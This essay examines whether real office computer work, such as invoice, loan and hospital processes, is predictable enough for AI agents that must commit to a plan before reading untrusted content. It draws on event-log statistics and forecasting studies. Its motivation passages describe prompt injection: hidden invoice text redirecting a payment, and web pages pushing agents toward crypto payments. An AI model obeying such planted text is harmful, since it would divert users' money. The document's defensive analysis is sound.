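# How predictable real computer work is, and what that implies for constraining autonomous agents

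## What it means for computer work to be predictable

Computer work is work that someone does by operating software, such as entering orders, checking claims, or copying figures from one system into another. It is predictable to the extent that a person or a program can know beforehand what a task will involve. This has mattered to companies since the 1990s, when they began replacing people with workflow software for repetitive tasks. Many of those projects failed, partly because the real processes were much more complicated than the models of them, according to van der Aalst's *On the Pareto Principle in Process Mining, Task Mining, and Robotic Process Automation*. Predictability now matters for AI agents that operate computers too. Some designs make the agent commit to a plan before it reads anything an outsider could have written. This protects the agent against one kind of attack, but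 the protection works only as far as someone can foresee how the task will go.

### One invoice, paid four ways

Suppose a paint maker has received an order of raw material, and the supplier's invoice arrives in the accounts inbox. A clerk opens it, finds the purchase order, checks the invoice amount against the order and the delivery record, enters the invoice and releases the payment. If the amount is off by a freight charge, the clerk phones someone.

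A script can do the same job through the same screens. Using scripts that follow fixed rules to operate existing software through its user interface is called robotic process automation (RPA). Van der Aalst explains that RPA is attractive because a company can adopt it without changing its underlying systems. The script reads the amount from a particular field, compares it and types. If its author wrote no rule for freight charges, the script either stops or continues and gets it wrong.

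A computer-use agent is an AI model that does tasks by viewing a screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. The user states a goal in ordinary language, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, by Sager, Meyer and colleagues, identifies as the difference between these agents and scripted robots. Most agents look at the screen, act, look at the result and then choose the next action. Such an agent could notice the freight line and check the delivery terms. It would also read everything else on the invoice, including, say, an instruction in white type to send the money to a different account. This is called prompt injection, where text or images in the agent's surroundings act as instructions its user never gave.

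A plan-constrained agent gets its plan from the clerk's request alone, before any software opens the invoice, and may then take only the actions in that plan. The plan can include branches, such as paying if the amounts match, holding the invoice if the goods have not arrived, and passing it to a person if it exceeds the order. The white type cannot add a step to the plan, but the agent also cannot add a branch for a freight charge if the plan has no suitable one.

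Researchers who study such work start from an event log, where each entry records an activity, its time and the case it belongs to. A case is one instance of the process. In van der Aalst's sample log, one case is a purchase order that the company created on 27 April 2020, sent on the 28th, recorded as received and invoiced on the 29th, and paid on the 30th. This sequence of activities is the case's trace, and cases with the same trace belong to the same variant.

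An exception is a situation that the plan, script or procedure in use does not provide for, whether or not it is rare. The sample data in the *OCEL (Object-Centric Event Log) 2.0 Specification* (2024), a standard for recording event logs, include a payment block that is set at 7:30 one day in February 2022 and removed at 23:30 the same day. That is a detour rather than an exception, because any sensible invoice procedure provides for payment blocks. In the same data, an invoice arrives at 9:00 but its purchase order is not created until 17:00, because someone bought first and did the paperwork afterwards. This is an exception for a plan that begins with finding the purchase order, since there is none for the first eight hours.

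### Repeated, forecastable, enumerable

People who call invoice work predictable may mean any of three things. The work may be repeated, meaning that most cases follow a path that earlier cases took. It may be forecastable, meaning that someone who has watched a case so far can guess its next step. Or it may be enumerable, meaning that someone can list in advance every situation that may arise, without knowing which one will.

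Real invoice handling is repetitive to a degree. For ICPM's *BPI Challenge 2019* (2019), a contest run alongside a process-mining conference, a multinational paint and coatings company released a log of 251,734 cases, each one line of a purchase order. In *Efficient and Compliant Purchase Order Handling*, Gutermuth, Lahann and colleagues (2019) found that 79,487 cases followed the same path of five activities, from creating the order line to clearing the invoice. That is over a third of the cases in the largest of the log's four categories. They also counted 11,973 different paths in the whole log.

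Work can be repetitive and still hard to forecast. Van der Aalst gives a toy log of 100 cases in which 70 run a, b, c, d and 30 run a, c, b, d. Suppose b is the arrival of the goods and c the arrival of the invoice. Every case follows one of two common sequences, but the best guess after step a is still wrong 30% of the time. The usual measure of this uncertainty is entropy, minus the sum of p log₂ p over the variants, where p is each variant's share of the cases. Here it is 0.88 bits, not far below the 1 bit of a fair coin. The two sequences are easy to list, though, and a plan with a branch for each handles all 100 cases, even if its author can't predict which branch the next case will take.

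A case can also be easy to predict one step at a time but hard to predict as a whole. A rent contract in the paint company's log is one order line with 12 goods receipts, each with its own invoice, and ICPM mentions logistics services with hundreds of receipts for a single line. Partway through such a case, "another receipt" is a safe guess, but the whole trace may still match no other in the log because small differences add up. If a forecaster is right 98% of the time at each step, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting 200 steps in a row right is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%. Even so, one loop in a plan ("for each receipt, match its invoice") covers 12 receipts or 300. A count of variants can therefore overstate what someone writing a plan has to foresee, because the plan must provide for the situations that might occur but need not list every sequence of them.

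The difficult case is work that is repeated and mostly forecastable, but whose possible steps nobody can list in full. *Balancing Efficiency and Risk in Procure to Pay* (Porter, Masse and colleagues, 2019) looks closely at one high-value supplier in the same log. In a number of that supplier's cases, everything went properly up to payment. Then, more than 120 days later, someone cancelled the invoice receipt, entered a new one and cleared the invoice again, all within a few minutes. The log doesn't record why. Porter and colleagues suspect a correction of price or quantity, possibly a benign one. These cases barely lower the score of a forecaster who assumes that nothing happens after payment, because forecasting scores average over many steps. Someone writing a plan would have had to think of these cases beforehand, work out what causes them, and decide when paying again is right.

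A branching plan needs enumerability because it is fixed in advance and has only the branches its author gave it. A forecaster, by contrast, can revise its guess after every event. High scores for repetition or forecasting therefore do not show whether a branching plan will work. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), who built a plan-constrained agent for computer use, are making a claim about enumeration when they call interface workflows "structurally predictable".

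Anyone can complete a list of situations by adding "in all other situations, stop and ask a person". Plans should contain that line, but counting it makes every task enumerable by definition, and the word stops being useful. A more useful measure is a plan's coverage, the share of situations met in practice for which it has a *suitable* branch. For example, a plan might include the rule "if the amounts differ, stop". In the paint company's log, Porter and colleagues found at least one amount that did not match the order in 1.1% of completed cases, but in 53% of the cases for services. Many of the mismatched amounts were near-multiples of the expected one, perhaps because people had confused unit prices with totals. The rule would rarely stop the work for ordinary goods, but for services it would send more than half the cases to a person, which is hard to call automation even though whoever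 wrote the plan foresaw the mismatch.

### Business steps, commands and screens

Whether someone can list the situations also depends on how finely they describe the work. "Record the invoice" is a business step. Carrying it out takes a series of application commands: open the form, enter the amount, choose a tax code, save. An even finer description includes the state of the screen at each moment, such as where the Save button is, whether it is greyed out, and whether a notice about an expired session covers it.

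Business event logs mostly describe the top level. *A Reference Data Model for Process-Related User Interaction Logs* (Abb and Rehse, 2022) deals with records of individual clicks and keystrokes. In its worked example, creating a keyword in a piece of business software is a task of five steps but produces 20 recorded events, even after all the typing and clicking on the login form is combined into a single event called "login". Abb and Rehse combine these actions because a mistyped password makes no difference to the outcome and would only add noise. That is reasonable for their purpose, but an agent logging in has to deal with a rejected password.

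So work looks more regular at a higher level partly because the description omits detail, and partly because the omitted choices multiply. If a clerk can carry out each of five business steps in three harmless ways, one variant at the business level corresponds to 3⁵, or 243, different sequences of commands. Filtering has a similar effect within a single level. Van der Aalst shows an example log of 14,992 cases, no two of which are alike. Once he removes the infrequent activities, 20 variants remain, and four of them cover 80% of the cases. He recommends this sort of filtering for finding the mainstream work that is worth automating, and would leave the rare behaviour to people. But a filtered log is a poor guide to how well a fixed plan would work, because the activities he removes are the ones the plan's author is most likely to have missed.

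Sometimes the higher level is the less predictable one. The service purchases in the paint company's log follow a great many sequences, depending on how often the supplier delivered, but Gutermuth and colleagues found only 15 distinct activities in them. Someone could write reliable instructions for each activity and still be unable to predict the sequence in any given case.

Working through a screen adds two problems. The first is that a command such as "send this email to this address" has a clear meaning wherever it occurs, while the effect of a click depends on what is at those coordinates. Foerster and colleagues point out that the same click could log the user in, delete data or open a malicious site. The second is that every click can land where it should without the task getting done. *Work Agents* (2026) notes that interface operations also have to produce the task's intended outcome,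 which may depend on objects the interface does not show. For example, an agent can fill in a payment form correctly, but the supplier may remain unpaid because of a block in another part of the system.

An experiment from a Brazilian breast clinic shows that a job can be predictable at the business level but less so at the level of the interface. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, automated the fetching of mammography and ultrasound reports from a laboratory's web portal, once with an RPA script and once with an AI agent. The business steps are nearly always the same: find the patient, pick the right exams and download the reports. But the portal had no download button, so the software had to use the print function. The cards that listed the exams had inconsistent titles, and some showed no information at all. Letters about upcoming operations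 had names similar to those of the reports. Four of the 69 patients had no registration at the laboratory. While exploring the portal, the developers found a side panel that displayed the text of each report, and they built both systems around it.

After that the script did better than the agent. Over two rounds a week apart, it decided correctly whether to collect an exam 98.90% of the time, against 96.49% for the agent. It took 16 seconds per patient where the agent took 207, and cost 3 cents per report against 19. The test covered one portal and a lightweight model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite), and the paper's conclusion is limited to a stable interface, so the result gives little idea of what happens when the laboratory redesigns its pages. I think it is more telling that the screens became predictable because people looked at them before writing the script. A planner that has to commit to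 its actions before seeing the screen can't do that, unless someone gives it what earlier visitors learned.

### Why anyone fixes the plan first

Prompt injection is the main reason not to let the agent look at the screen and decide as it goes, which otherwise seems the natural choice. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data and simply continues a stream of text. He thinks developers may never fully eliminate the attack, and advises them to restrict what the system can do by means that do not rely on the model's judgement. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency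 payments. A plan fixed before the agent reads the invoice provides control-flow integrity, the guarantee that outside content cannot add actions to the plan or reorder them, but it does not stop a legitimate "pay" step from using a forged account number. A fixed plan also lets a person review the actions before any money moves. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* recommends asking for confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that users may click through such requests without reading them, and one plan is easier to read properly than a long series of pop-ups. Afterwards, an auditor can compare what the agent did with what the plan allowed.

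These benefits last as long as the work stays within the plan. If an invoice has no purchase order and the plan doesn't cover that case, the agent can stop and hand it to a person, which takes up someone's attention. It can follow the nearest branch of the plan and perhaps pay the wrong amount. Or it can make a new plan after reading the invoice, but then the supplier's text can influence the plan again. An accounts department could tolerate any of these once in a thousand invoices if the sums were small, but at one in five it would probably prefer to go back to using clerks.

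## Event logs: how many paths real cases take

To judge a plan-constrained agent, an accounts department needs some idea of how often handling an invoice will mean departing from the plan. Event logs are the natural place to look, since many companies already keep them and a few have published theirs. A log shows how many different paths the cases took, how many cases shared each path, and how many paths occurred only once. How often a given plan would have failed can't be read from the log, because nobody was following that plan at the time.

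### Counting variants

The crudest measure is the number of variants. Dividing it by the number of cases gives a ratio that is close to 0 when nearly all cases repeat a few sequences, and that reaches 1 when no two cases are alike. Trace entropy, which the previous section worked out for a toy log, also reflects how evenly the cases fall across the variants. *Towards Quantifying Privacy in Process Mining* (2020) uses the same formula, and defines its maximum as the value for a log in which every trace is unique. For N cases that maximum is log₂ N. (Some authors use the word "variant" differently. Taymouri, La Rosa and colleagues (2019), in *Business Process Variant Analysis*, apply it to any group of cases that share an attribute, such as all the claims from one country.)

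Van der Aalst compares three small logs of 100 cases each. The first is the toy log from the previous section, with two variants and an entropy of 0.88 bits. The second is nearly the same, but the two original sequences have 65 and 25 cases instead of 70 and 30, and the other ten cases each have one extra step. There are five different extra steps, each occurring in two cases. This adds only 10 events to the original 400, but raises the number of variants from two to seven and the entropy to 1.47 bits. For the third log, he inserts random events until every case is unique, which gives 100 variants and 6.64 bits, the maximum for 100 cases. The original routine is still recognisable among the random events, but van der Aalst notes that neither the variant count nor the entropy reflects it.

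None of these measures gives the share of cases on rare paths, though the ratio is easily misread that way. Suppose a claims office and a permit office each have 1,000 cases and 200 variants, a ratio of 20%. In the claims office, 801 cases follow one path and the other 199 each follow a path of their own. In the permit office, every path has exactly five cases. About a fifth of the claims are therefore one-offs, while none of the permits are. Yet entropy is lower for the claims, at 2.2 bits against 7.6 for the permits, because it measures how hard it is to guess which path a case will take. Someone writing a branching plan would still much prefer the permit office, because its paths are easy to list even though it is hard to guess which one a case will follow.

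### Thirty-two real logs

*The Connection between Process Complexity of Event Sequences and Models* (Augusto, Mendling and colleagues, 2021) has the widest set of counts. It covers 32 logs, 20 public and 12 private, from healthcare, finance, government and IT services. The number of variants ranges from about 0.01% to 100% of the number of cases, and the median, calculated from the paper's table, is just under 20%.

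A log can be at the bottom of that range because its cases are short, rather than because the work is standardised. One private log has 43,514 cases and only four variants, but its average case is about two events long. A better example of regular work is a private log of 739 cases that all go through the same six steps. A log at the top of the range has 225 cases, averaging 40 events each, and no two follow the same path.

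The table below lists six of these logs and a hospital emergency department log analysed in *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* (Fasolino, 2026). The last column shows how many cases the most common variants cover, which can't be determined from the ratio alone.

| Log | Cases | Variants | Variants ÷ cases | Events per case | Cases on the most common variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
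| Traffic fines | 150,370 | 301 | 0.2% | 3.7 | top 1: 38% |
| Paint company's orders, largest category | 220,810 | 2,706 | 1.2% | 4.4 | top 1: 36% |
| Closed IT problems, 2013 | 1,487 | 183 | 12% | 4.5 | top 35: 83% |
| IT incidents, 2013 | 7,554 | 1,511 | 20% | 8.7 | top 178: 74% |
| Loan applications, 2012 | 13,087 | 4,371 | 33% | 20.0 | top 612: 71% |
| Emergency department | 1,754 | 884 | 50% | 9.3 | top 10: 21% |
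| Sepsis care | 1,050 | 846 | 81% | 14.5 | top 5: 15% |

The coverage figure for the traffic fines comes from *Navigating Process Mining* (2024), which reports that 56,482 of them follow a single variant. The figure for the paint company uses the count by Gutermuth and colleagues from the previous section. For the loans and the two IT logs, *A Novel Approach to Process Discovery with Enhanced Loop Handling* (2024) gives the number of cases and variants left after removing rare traces, and dividing these by the full totals shows how much the common variants cover. The sepsis figure is from *Optimizing Sepsis Care through Heuristics Methods in Process Mining* (2023), where only 46 patients followed the most common path. In the same paper, the 800 patients who went on to a normal ward followed 748 different paths, and the 110 who went to intensive care each followed a different path.

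The ratio also depends on the size of the log. If an office has a fixed set of paths, the ratio falls as the log grows because more cases repeat the same paths. Part of the gap between traffic fines and sepsis care is therefore due to the traffic fines log having 143 times as many cases. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the loan log is almost nine times the size of the log of closed IT problems and still has the higher ratio.

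### Whether a few paths cover most cases

People in process mining often cite the Pareto principle, or 80/20 rule. In van der Aalst's version, 20% of the variants often account for 80% of the cases. If this held generally, anyone writing plans could cover most of the work by studying a modest number of paths.

He cautions that the pattern may disappear in larger processes with longer traces, where most cases may be unique. In his own example, the log of 14,992 cases mentioned earlier, the pattern appears only after he removes the infrequent activities. Every case in the log as recorded is unique, so the entropy is 13.9 bits, the maximum for a log of that size. After filtering, the entropy falls to about 2.8 bits, and four of the 20 variants cover 80% of the cases, which fits the rule exactly.

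If the most common 20% of variants cover 80% of the cases, the other 80% of variants must fit into the remaining 20% of cases. Each variant needs at least one case, so with S variants and N cases, 0.8S can be no larger than 0.2N, and S/N can be no larger than 25%. Twelve of the 32 logs that Augusto and colleagues measured are above that limit, so the rule cannot hold in any of them. These include the loans, the sepsis log and all five logs of building permits.

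Below the limit, the 80/20 rule may hold or fail. It holds for the closed IT problems, where 19% of variants cover 83% of cases, and nearly holds for the IT incidents, where 12% cover 74%. The loans are above the limit but miss by less than one might expect, since the top 20% of variants cover about 73% of applications. The rule fails by much more in the hospitals. Covering 80% of patients takes over 500 of the 884 variants in the emergency department and at least 636 of 846, or three quarters, in sepsis care.

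Even where the rule holds, planning for the remaining cases takes a lot of work. Beyond the 35 common paths for closed IT problems, another 148 paths cover only 251 cases in total. If each path needed its own plan, each additional plan would cover fewer than two cases on average. One clever branch might cover many of these paths at once, but we can't tell from the log whether such a branch exists.

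### The chance of a path nobody has seen

A plan has to work on future cases, but a log contains only past ones. In *SpeciAL4PM*, Kabierski, Imenkamp and colleagues (2024) address this by borrowing from ecology. They treat the log as a sample and each variant as a species, so paths missing from the log are like species that a survey missed. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) frames the same problem as finding the probability that the next ball drawn from an urn has a new colour, given the balls drawn so far.

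The Good–Turing estimate is the standard way to estimate the chance that the next case will follow an unseen path. Alan Turing developed it while working on German codes in the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimate is f₁/N, where f₁ is the number of variants that occur exactly once and N is the number of cases in the log. This is sensible because if we remove a random case from the log and treat it as the next one to arrive, its path will be new only if no other case followed it, and the chance of picking such a case is exactly f₁/N.

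Published tables seldom give f₁, but S and N are enough to put limits on it. It can't exceed S, the number of variants. There is also a lower limit, because every variant that is not a one-off has at least two cases:

N ≥ f₁ + 2(S − f₁), and therefore f₁ ≥ 2S − N.

Dividing by N puts the estimate between 2S/N − 1 and S/N. A negative lower limit gives no information. For sepsis care, with 846 variants in 1,050 cases, the estimated chance that the next patient follows a new path is between 61% and 81%. It is at most 0.2% for traffic fines and at most 1.2% for the largest category of the paint company's orders.

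Extra detail narrows the range for some logs. Removing rare traces from the loan log took out 3,754 applications and about as many variants, so nearly all of these applications had a unique path, and the estimate is close to 29%. For the emergency department, the simple limits of 1% and 50% are almost useless, but Fasolino lists the ten most common variants with their case counts. Setting these aside leaves 874 variants and 1,381 cases, so at least 2 × 874 − 1,381 = 367 patients, or 21% of the total, had a unique path. The upper limit falls to 48% because the tenth most common variant has 20 cases and no remaining variant can have more, so at least 27 of them must have more than one case to account for all 1,381.

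These figures cover the whole range discussed in the previous section, from one exception in a thousand invoices, which was tolerable, to one in five, which was not. Half of the 32 logs have a ratio below 20%, so at most one case in five should follow a new path. In two of the private logs, at least 95% of the next cases are expected to follow a new path.

Good–Turing does not estimate how many unseen paths there are. For that, Imenkamp, Kabierski and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams*, use an estimator called Chao1, which also needs f₂, the number of variants that occur exactly twice:

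estimated total = S + f₁² / (2f₂).

A sample in which many species occur once and few occur twice has probably missed many others. The worked example treats activities as species. The sequence A, B, A, C, B, D, A, C, E contains five different activities. Two of them (D and E) occur once and two (B and C) occur twice. The estimate is 5 + 4/4 = 6, so one activity has probably not appeared yet.

For sepsis care, the same limits on f₁ give a minimum for this estimate. At least 642 variants occur once and at most 204 occur twice, so the estimate is at least 846 + 642²/408, or about 1,856 variants. By that estimate, the log contains fewer than half of the paths that exist, and Chao1 is itself a lower bound. The total may not be meaningful here, because the method assumes a finite number of species, while a nurse can repeat a blood test any number of times and create a new path each time. The probability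 of a new path doesn't have this problem. It is also more useful to a planner, because an office could have thousands of unseen paths that together account for one case in 500.

### New paths made of familiar steps

A new path can consist entirely of familiar steps. The emergency department's 884 variants are all arrangements of six activities: entering, triage, a check of vital signs, two kinds of medication step, and discharge. A case with four checks is a different variant from one with three, but a loop that repeats the check covers both, as with the paint company's receipts.

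Process discovery algorithms are designed to combine many paths into one map. Researchers score the map for fitness, which measures how well it can reproduce the recorded traces, and for precision, which falls when the map also allows sequences that nobody recorded. Both scores have a maximum of 1. Fasolino's map of the emergency department reproduces all 1,754 stays without error and has a precision of 0.71. In the map, triage, checks and medication can happen in parallel after entry, and staff can skip or repeat any of them before discharge. He concludes that the map can only describe what happened, because the hospital has no standard path to prescribe.

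Augusto and colleagues ran three algorithms on each of their logs, and the quality of the resulting maps varied widely between kinds of work. For traffic fines, the Split Miner algorithm produced a map with 22 elements, a fitness of 1.00 and a precision of 0.97, which makes it nearly as complete and tight as a map can be. For the loans, which had 4,371 variants, its map had 51 elements, a fitness of 0.96 and a precision of 0.81. No algorithm did as well on both measures for sepsis care. Inductive Miner achieved a fitness of 0.99 but a precision of only 0.45, while Split Miner raised the precision to 0.86 but lowered the fitness to 0.76.

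The loan result is the most encouraging of these for plan-constrained agents. Nearly three in ten applications follow a path of their own, yet a map of moderate size covers almost all of the recorded behaviour. A high chance of a new path is therefore weak evidence that a branching plan will fail. Long cases seem to cause more trouble than numerous variants. Across the 32 logs, the combined fitness and precision score of Split Miner's maps had a rank correlation of −0.61 with average case length, against −0.43 with the ratio of variants to cases.

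But a map still contains much less than a plan. It shows that at some point an officer may either call the applicant or assess the file, but the plan's author has to supply the conditions for choosing between them. A very permissive map is also a poor constraint, because an agent that may do any step at any time can do a lot of damage while staying within it.

### When the process changes

All these estimates assume that the next case comes from the same process as the earlier ones, which is no longer true when the process drifts. Imenkamp and colleagues distinguish four kinds of drift. A sudden drift is an abrupt change, such as when a new approval rule takes effect. A recurring drift returns with the seasons. A gradual drift starts in one setting and spreads to the rest, and an incremental drift consists of many small changes.

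Suppose the authority that issues the traffic fines adds a compulsory notice to every case from tomorrow. Based on the old log, the estimated chance of a new path is still 0.2% or less, and it barely changes after a hundred of the new cases have joined the other 150,370. If those hundred cases all follow the same new path, only the first counts as new under Good–Turing. A fixed plan without the notice fails on all hundred, and keeps failing until someone rewrites it. The estimate is therefore too optimistic for plans in general, because it counts a path as known once one case has followed it, even if nobody has added that path to the plan.

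Using only recent cases helps, but it is hard to choose how many. A sample that is too small misses ordinary variety, and one that is too large includes procedures that people have abandoned. Imenkamp and colleagues adjust the sample size continuously, extending the sample until the species seen so far cover enough of the estimated probability. They tested how well this handles drift using synthetic logs, where the experimenters decide when the process changes and can check whether the method detects it. These tests therefore don't show how fast real office procedures drift.

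### What distorts the counts

Some of the variety in an event log comes from how people recorded and prepared it. The most common cause is parallel work. If five checks on a loan are independent, staff can finish them in 120 different orders, and a tool that puts events into a single sequence counts up to 120 variants, even though a plan needs only one instruction to complete all five checks.

Imprecise timestamps make this worse. *Defining and visualizing process execution variants from partially ordered event data* (Schuster, Zerbato and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a mortgage application in which the property inspection and the calculation of the loan-to-value ratio are both recorded at 00:00:00 on 5 July, presumably because the system stored only the date. An ordinary tool still has to put one of them first. *Extracting and Pre-Processing Event Logs* (Fahland, 2022) notes that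 events with equal timestamps can be validly ordered in more than one way. That may be why *Navigating Process Mining* counts 231 variants in the traffic fines log, while Augusto and colleagues count 301.

Schuster and colleagues counted overlapping steps as parallel and recounted the variants in the 2012 loan log at different time resolutions. They found 3,830 variants with timestamps in milliseconds, 5,241 with days and 4,080 with months. Coarser times can produce more variants because they can make cases with the same order of steps look different. For example, an officer might always check a file and phone the applicant two working hours later. Exact times show the same order in every case, but with dates only, the steps look parallel if both happen on the same day and sequential if the call has to wait until the next day.

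In the emergency department log, triage follows entry by exactly one second in all 1,754 stays, which Fasolino attributes to the software writing both events as one combined record. Yet two of the ten most common variants have a check of vital signs between entry and triage. Nobody can check vital signs in under a second, so those two variants are probably products of the recording. Fasolino had already merged events with identical timestamps within each stay, which reduced the log from 25,115 events to 16,826. Without that merging, the number of variants could have been even higher.

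Analysts also choose what to treat as a case. In Fahland's example, a single entry in a company's records refers to an order, a user and a customer, and other entries also refer to a delivery. An analyst can follow any one of these through the records, and will get different traces each time. The paint company's log follows single order lines. If its analysts had followed whole purchase orders, the clerks' work would have been the same, but an order with ten lines would have mixed ten sets of receipts and invoices in one trace, and hardly any two large orders would have matched.

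The distortions so far mostly inflate the number of paths, or at least make it arbitrary. Work done outside the system makes the count too low. Van der Aalst describes how people act as hidden "glue" between IT systems, carrying information from one to another without either system recording it. When the clerk from the previous section phones a supplier about a freight charge, the log may show only a longer wait before payment. The six activities in the emergency department's log don't include an examination by a doctor, a blood test or a scan. Two consecutive checks of vital signs are 93 minutes apart on average, and Fasolino can't tell from the log whether the department was short of nurses or the patient was waiting for a bed or a test result. These unrecorded steps are a serious problem for someone writing a plan, because the phone call may be the point where the case stopped being routine.

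Researchers also remove rare behaviour before they publish or analyse a log. *Data underlying the paper* (Augusto, Conforti and colleagues, 2019) describes the 12 public logs that went into the later study of 32, and reports that seven had their infrequent behaviour removed in pre-processing. According to *Efficient Conformance Checking using Approximate Alignment Computation with Tandem Repeats* (2020), researchers did this because most discovery algorithms ran out of memory on the unfiltered logs of building permits and of a later set of loans. Even after filtering, all seven are among the 12 logs that are too varied for the 80/20 rule.

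Filtering can remove most of a log's cases. *A Novel Approach to Process Discovery with Enhanced Loop Handling* removed infrequent traces from one of the building-permit logs, which left 44 cases. Augusto and colleagues' copy of that log, already filtered once, has 902. The paint company's figures also need caution. Augusto and colleagues' three extracts from that company's log have four to eight activity names each, but Gutermuth and colleagues found 15 in the service purchases alone. Someone probably simplified the extracts, and if so, 1.2% understates how much the orders vary.

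The logs available to researchers are not a random sample of computer work. Many of the public ones come from contests, whose organisers want data that will keep analysts busy, which may favour messy processes. On the other hand, a log exists only where an organisation has numbered each case, named the activities and made people enter them in a system. Such work is likely to be more regular than the rest of what people do at their desks. For example, none of the 32 logs records someone sorting out a disputed hotel bill using browser tabs and an old email thread.

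## Prediction tests: how well the next step can be forecast

A case can take a path nobody has recorded before and still be predictable from one step to the next. Nearly three in ten of the 2012 loan applications took a unique path, but someone who had watched one of them up to a given point might well have guessed the bank's next step. Process-mining researchers have spent years building programs that make such guesses, because a company that foresees a delay or a rule violation has time to prevent it. Their results show how predictable recorded work is, at least at the level of business steps.

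### How the test works

The researchers divide a log into training cases and test cases. After a program has learned from the training cases, they give it the first part of a test case, called the prefix, and it predicts the next activity. A case with five activities yields four predictions, or five if the program also has to predict when the case ends. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct.

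Accuracy reveals little about how well a program predicts rare activities. Suppose the next step is to clear an invoice in 95 out of 100 cases and to block the payment in the other five. A program that always predicts "clear" is 95% accurate but never predicts a block. Many researchers therefore also report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each activity, which counts a rare activity as much as a common one. An activity's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the program was right when it predicted that activity) and recall (the share of the activity's occurrences it predicted). In the example, F1 is 0.97 for clearing and 0 for blocking, so macro-F1 is 0.49.

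### How much history a forecast needs

The simplest useful forecaster predicts the activity that most often followed the current one in the training cases. A slightly better version uses the last two or four activities. In *A Framework for Streaming Event-Log Prediction in Business Processes*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2024) compared forecasters of this kind with an LSTM, a neural network that reads a case one activity at a time and keeps a running memory of it. The table gives each method's accuracy on six logs.

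| Log | No history | Last activity | Last two | Last four | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis care | 21% | 56% | 58% | 62% | 64% |
| Loan applications, 2012 | 20% | 65% | 82% | 85% | 86% |
| IT incidents, 2013 | 42% | 61% | 70% | 70% | 71% |
| IT incidents, 2014 | 17% | 38% | 48% | 49% | 52% |
| Farm subsidies, 2018 | 18% | 57% | 63% | 72% | 82% |
| Paint company's orders | 17% | 60% | 72% | 74% | 75% |

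The last few activities contain most of what a forecaster can learn from the sequence. Counting with the last four comes within four percentage points of the LSTM's accuracy on every log except the farm subsidies. Using more activities can lower accuracy. For sepsis care, it drops to 53% when the count uses the last seven, because few earlier patients went through the same seven in the same order.

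Combining several counts helps a little more. Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Simple Agents*, averaged the predictions of four counts that used between two and five past activities. The combination slightly beat an LSTM on sepsis care (65.7% against 64.9%) and came within 1.5 percentage points of it on the 2013 IT incidents and two logs of loan applications. They also tried a method that sets the memory length automatically, starting with a short memory and moving to a longer one once the longer one has been ahead 20 times. It did about as well. On the farm subsidies, though, the best of these combinations reached only 76%, against 82% for the LSTM. Those cases average 57 events, the most of any log in the comparison, so much earlier events may still affect the next step.

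### Repeated prefixes and a ceiling on accuracy

A program that has only memorised old cases could score well on this test if the new cases look the same. In *A Discussion on Generalization in Next-Activity Prediction*, Abb, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2023) measured this overlap in five commonly used logs, from a help desk, an IT department, two loan processes and a research competition. They split each log into training and test cases six times, five at random and once by date. In every log, more than 80% of the test prefixes had already occurred in the training cases, and in two logs close to 100% had.

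They then built a deliberately naive lookup. For a prefix that has appeared before, it predicts the most common continuation. Otherwise, it predicts from the last activity alone. In the two logs with almost complete overlap, the lookup was as accurate as a modern neural network that also used facts such as who had done each step. In the other three, it was a few points less accurate.

Even there, both programs scored well below 100%, because cases with identical prefixes continue in different ways. In van der Aalst's toy log from the first section, the best guess after the first activity is wrong in 30 of the 100 cases, and all later steps are certain. Each case requires three predictions, so the best possible score is 270 out of 300, or 90%, even for a program that has seen every prefix many times. A longer follow-up, *Learning from the Data to Predict the Process* (Pfeiffer, Abb and colleagues,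 2025), found that this ceiling is below 80% for the help desk, although nearly all of its prefixes are repeats.

The ceiling is too low if some fact outside the sequence, such as the amount of a loan, would have determined how the case continued. It is also too high for logs with many rare prefixes, because a prefix that occurs only once in the test cases has only one recorded continuation and counts as perfectly predictable.

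Pfeiffer and colleagues also tested prediction on sequences the model could not have memorised. They trained an LSTM on the earlier half of the 2017 loan applications and tested it on the later half, where it was right 87% of the time. On only the prefixes that had not occurred in training, its accuracy was 81%. A second network, which also used facts about the case, fell from 91% to 83%. On the 2012 loans, the LSTM lost only three points, but the second network lost eleven. The networks therefore kept most of their accuracy on new paths, which makes sense if those paths consist of familiar steps.

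Predictions get less accurate when a case contains unfamiliar steps. In a simulated process, Pfeiffer and colleagues replaced two activities in the test prefixes with activities absent from the training cases. The LSTM's accuracy fell from 89% to 75%, and the other network's from nearly 100% to 56%. The test was still mild, because the activity to be predicted was always a familiar one. These programs can only predict activities that appear in the training cases, so if a company introduces a new kind of check, they can't predict it until someone retrains them.

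### What larger models add

If the forecasting models were too weak, larger ones should do much better. *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (Weytjens and Weber, 2026) compares a count based only on the last activity with LSTMs, small Transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) and pretrained language models with up to 4 billion parameters. The comparison uses seven logs: two of loan applications, one of building permits, one of the paint company's orders, and three of travel expenses and payment requests.

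The language models clearly beat the count only on the two loan logs. On most of the others, the count matched them or came close. It ran in one or two seconds, while the largest family of models took between four minutes and almost five hours. Small Transformers trained only on the log often did better than both. None of the earlier papers that Weytjens and Weber cite on this task included such a simple comparison, so some of the progress those papers reported may be small in practice.

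This result covers only models that are small by current standards. Weytjens and Weber also replaced the models' vocabulary with codes for the activities, so the models could not use anything they had learned from text about how offices handle invoices or loans. They suspect that this mismatch is one reason pretraining didn't help. A larger model that could read the activities' names and the documents in the case might do better.

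The 2024 figures from Bollig and colleagues also fit badly with the result for the paint company. A count that used the last two activities instead of one raised accuracy on that log from 60% to 72%, so looking further back helped. The two teams cleaned and divided the log differently, which may explain the disagreement. Either way, these programs can make most of their correct forecasts from only the last one or two activities.

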